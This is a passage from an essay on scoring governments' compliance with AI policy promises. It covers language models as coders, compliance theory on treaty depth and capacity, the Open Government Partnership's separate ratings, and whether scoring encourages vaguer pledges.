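Checking hundreds of promises by hand is expensive, so researchers have tested whether large language models can do the coding. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* repeated the coding from 14 political science papers with 13 models. On manifesto sentences, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had an agreement score of about 0.44 with the original coders, almost exactly the same as the coders had with one another.

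Agreement depended more on the task than on whether the coders were experts or models. In one comparison, experts gave identical codes 93% of the time, and the models matched them 90% of the time. In another, the figures were 60% and 56%. Coders disagreed mostly on ambiguous texts, and clearer instructions reduced the disagreement. Replacing people with models would therefore do little to make scoring more consistent if a tracker's rules leave "work towards" undefined.

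*Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) reports a similar result for privacy policies. A language model classified 3,726 passages that three people had already coded. Its kappa against the majority human view was 0.63. Its accuracy was 81% on passages where the three people had agreed, but only 58% where they had not. A tracker could therefore have a model and a person code each promise, and send any conflicts to a senior reviewer.

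Adding more models helps less than it seems to. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* warns that models from different companies probably share much of their training data and may make the same mistakes with legal texts. If three models all accept a press release as proof that an institute is operating, their agreement is not further evidence that it is.

The older evidence is more mixed. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) reviews studies in which models beat experts at classifying political messages and others in which people did better, with newer models narrowing the gap. It also finds that results depend heavily on how researchers specify the coding rules. Cheaper models can give different answers when the items are in a different order, so a tracker that uses one should publish its instructions and the model version.

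Language models have been worse at finding evidence than at classifying claims. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on more than 24,000 claims checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The models performed well when researchers gave them a database of relevant fact-checks, but poorly when they had to search the web for evidence. Current models are likely to search better than those from 2025, but no model can find a staffing figure that a ministry has not published. Like a person, a model may also wrongly treat the lack of a published figure as evidence that the ministry has not acted. The safest use for now is to give a model a folder of budgets, laws and annual reports and have it identify the passages relevant to each promise.

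### Whether the promise made a difference

Even perfect coding would not solve the problem of attribution, which is whether a pledge caused the action that fulfilled it. Suppose three of the invented government's four original operating programmes already had budgets before it made its pledges. It has kept four promises, but only one of them could have led it to fund a programme. Counting only that promise lowers the score from 40% to 10%.

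The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the general version of this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They define an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States choose which agreements to sign, so they may comply with most of them because those agreements require little change.

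They therefore argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. If two countries agree to cut tariffs slightly, neither gains much by cheating, so a weak penalty or none is enough. Deep cuts give each country more to gain by secretly protecting its own industries, so the agreement needs a stronger penalty to hold. Countries that cannot arrange such a penalty will tend to sign the shallow agreement and keep it. Their good record therefore doesn't show whether a deep agreement could work without enforcement.

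Most of the highly scored AI promises are shallow in this sense. Governments had their own reasons to support AI in small firms or to attend another summit. A treaty limiting the training of dangerous models would be much deeper, since a country that stopped while its rivals continued could lose a commercial and military lead. If Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are right, a score of 94% for promoting inclusion at work should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether states would obey such a limit, and negotiators should plan for inspections and penalties even if the record looks good.

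In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states generally intend to obey the treaties they sign, and that many failures result from things such as ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time that large social changes take. They therefore favour clearer rules, regular reporting and practical help over punishment.

Several AI cases fit this account: no government was in charge of the Seoul thresholds, Kenya's institute has no documented means of running a model, and the EU's technical standards for high-risk AI were late. A low score in such cases is weak evidence that a government would defy a future treaty, especially one with precise definitions, a secretariat and money for poorer members. The Global Index also found that governments in the Global South had acted on a smaller share of their frameworks, as one would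 expect if capacity matters.

But a government may lack capacity because it has chosen not to pay for it. The British government gave its safety institute more money after security incidents, and other rich governments could choose to spend more. Ambiguous wording can also be deliberate. Negotiators who know that two governments disagree about risk thresholds may choose terms that let both sign.

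The two accounts predict different patterns of failure, so better data could help choose between them. If capacity is the main obstacle, failures should be most common among poorer governments and should become rarer when those governments receive money and expertise. If states are mostly avoiding the burdens of compliance, rich governments should fail as well, mainly on promises that would constrain their own companies or armed forces. The G7 scores can't separate these explanations because every member is wealthy and few of the AI promises scored were burdensome to keep.

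Election researchers compare the pledges of governing parties with those of losing parties, whose pledges are sometimes fulfilled anyway. A tracker could similarly estimate what would have happened without a promise by comparing countries that signed an AI declaration with countries that did not, before and after the signing. The comparison would be rough, because governments that sign may already differ from those that do not. It would still be better than treating every later action as an effect of the promise.

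### Designs that make scoring easier

The Open Government Partnership, which eight governments founded in 2011 to promote transparency and public participation, has dealt with some of these problems by not combining everything into one score. Its members write action plans with civil society groups, and some plans include commitments about public-sector algorithms. Reviewers from the partnership's Independent Reporting Mechanism then assess each commitment.

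For several years the reviewers rated how specific a commitment was, from "none" to "high", and separately rated how much of it the government had completed. They also rated whether the work had made government more open in practice. The partnership later simplified the specificity rating to whether a reviewer could verify the commitment at all. The table applies the three earlier ratings to some AI promises, using illustrative scores that are not the partnership's own.

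| Promise | Specificity | Completion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A final scientific report before the Paris summit | High, with a named product and a deadline | Complete | A shared source of evidence, with little sign that it changed policy |
| Proposals for risk thresholds before the Paris summit | Medium, because the product and date were only an ambition | Limited to preparatory work | None visible |
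| Inclusion and equal opportunity through AI at work, from the G7 summit in Apulia | Low | Substantial, with many separate programmes | Unmeasured |

With a single score, the scientific report and the promise on inclusion would rate about the same, since governments did well on both. The separate ratings show that the report was much easier to verify. They also prevent a completed but pointless task from looking like a success, because it would get a poor rating for its result.

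Reviewers using this method still have to judge whether a change in openness was marginal or major, and they disagree, as other coders do. Governments also choose what to put in their action plans, so they can fill them with easy tasks. Anyone who reads the partnership's ratings can see this, but the partnership cannot force a government to promise something harder.

Deadlines would help at least as much as better ratings. If two states promised to open a channel for AI incidents by 30 June 2027, with a named office on each side, anyone could check on that date whether they had done it. The date must be the same in every official version, which was not the case for the dialogue between the United States and China. States could also specify in a pledge what evidence would show they had kept it, such as a published budget line or a test report, so that governments and coders would not argue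 later about what was enough.

Trackers can improve their scoring without help from governments. They can publish their rules before the assessment period starts, archive each document they rely on, and release the individual scores with the reasons for them. A second reviewer should be able to score each entry from the same evidence without seeing the first score. A small project might be able to do this only for a sample, but even 50 cases scored twice would show whether reviewers applying the rules reach the same scores.

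Independent review costs money, and a government may share less with a reviewer it doesn't control. Some information about testing frontier models or military systems must also stay secret. One compromise is to let a reviewer with security clearance inspect the evidence and publish only a conclusion. Outsiders would then have to trust the reviewer, but that is still better than trusting the government whose commitment is under review.

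### Whether scoring encourages vaguer promises

A government that expects to be scored can protect itself by making a promise so vague that nobody can show it was broken. The G7 results give some reason for concern, since the two "work towards" promises from Hiroshima each scored 94%, while a promise from Kananaskis about a roadmap for critical minerals markets scored 31%. Three promises on different subjects are too few to show that vague wording causes high scores, but a tracker that rewards compliance and ignores specificity still gives governments a reason to make vague promises.

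Little evidence so far suggests that scoring has been the main cause of vague AI promises. The Bletchley Declaration was general in 2023, before trackers had scored any AI summit. Governments had other reasons to keep it general, such as getting both the United States and China to sign. The Paris Call of November 2026 was more specific than earlier summit declarations, even though more trackers existed by then to judge it. Its lack of deadlines might reflect fear of a bad score, but disagreement among the signatories or a rushed negotiation would explain it equally well.

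Researchers could check whether promises have become vaguer by rating every AI summit text since 2023 on the specificity scale that *Deep Ordinal Regression for Pledge Specificity Prediction* (2019) uses for promises in 22 Australian election manifestos. A rhetorical promise such as "We will put our country first" ranks near the bottom of that scale. A general promise, such as one to build a stronger economy, ranks higher, and a promise to create 2,000 jobs in Adelaide ranks higher still. However, changes of host and membership between summits would make it hard to isolate the effect of scoring.

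Trackers can weaken the incentive to make vague promises by reporting those promises instead of dropping them. If a declaration contains 100 promises and only ten are testable, a government that keeps all ten should not score 100%. Reporting "ten kept, 90 too vague to score" is more accurate and gives negotiators a reason to write the next promise more clearly.
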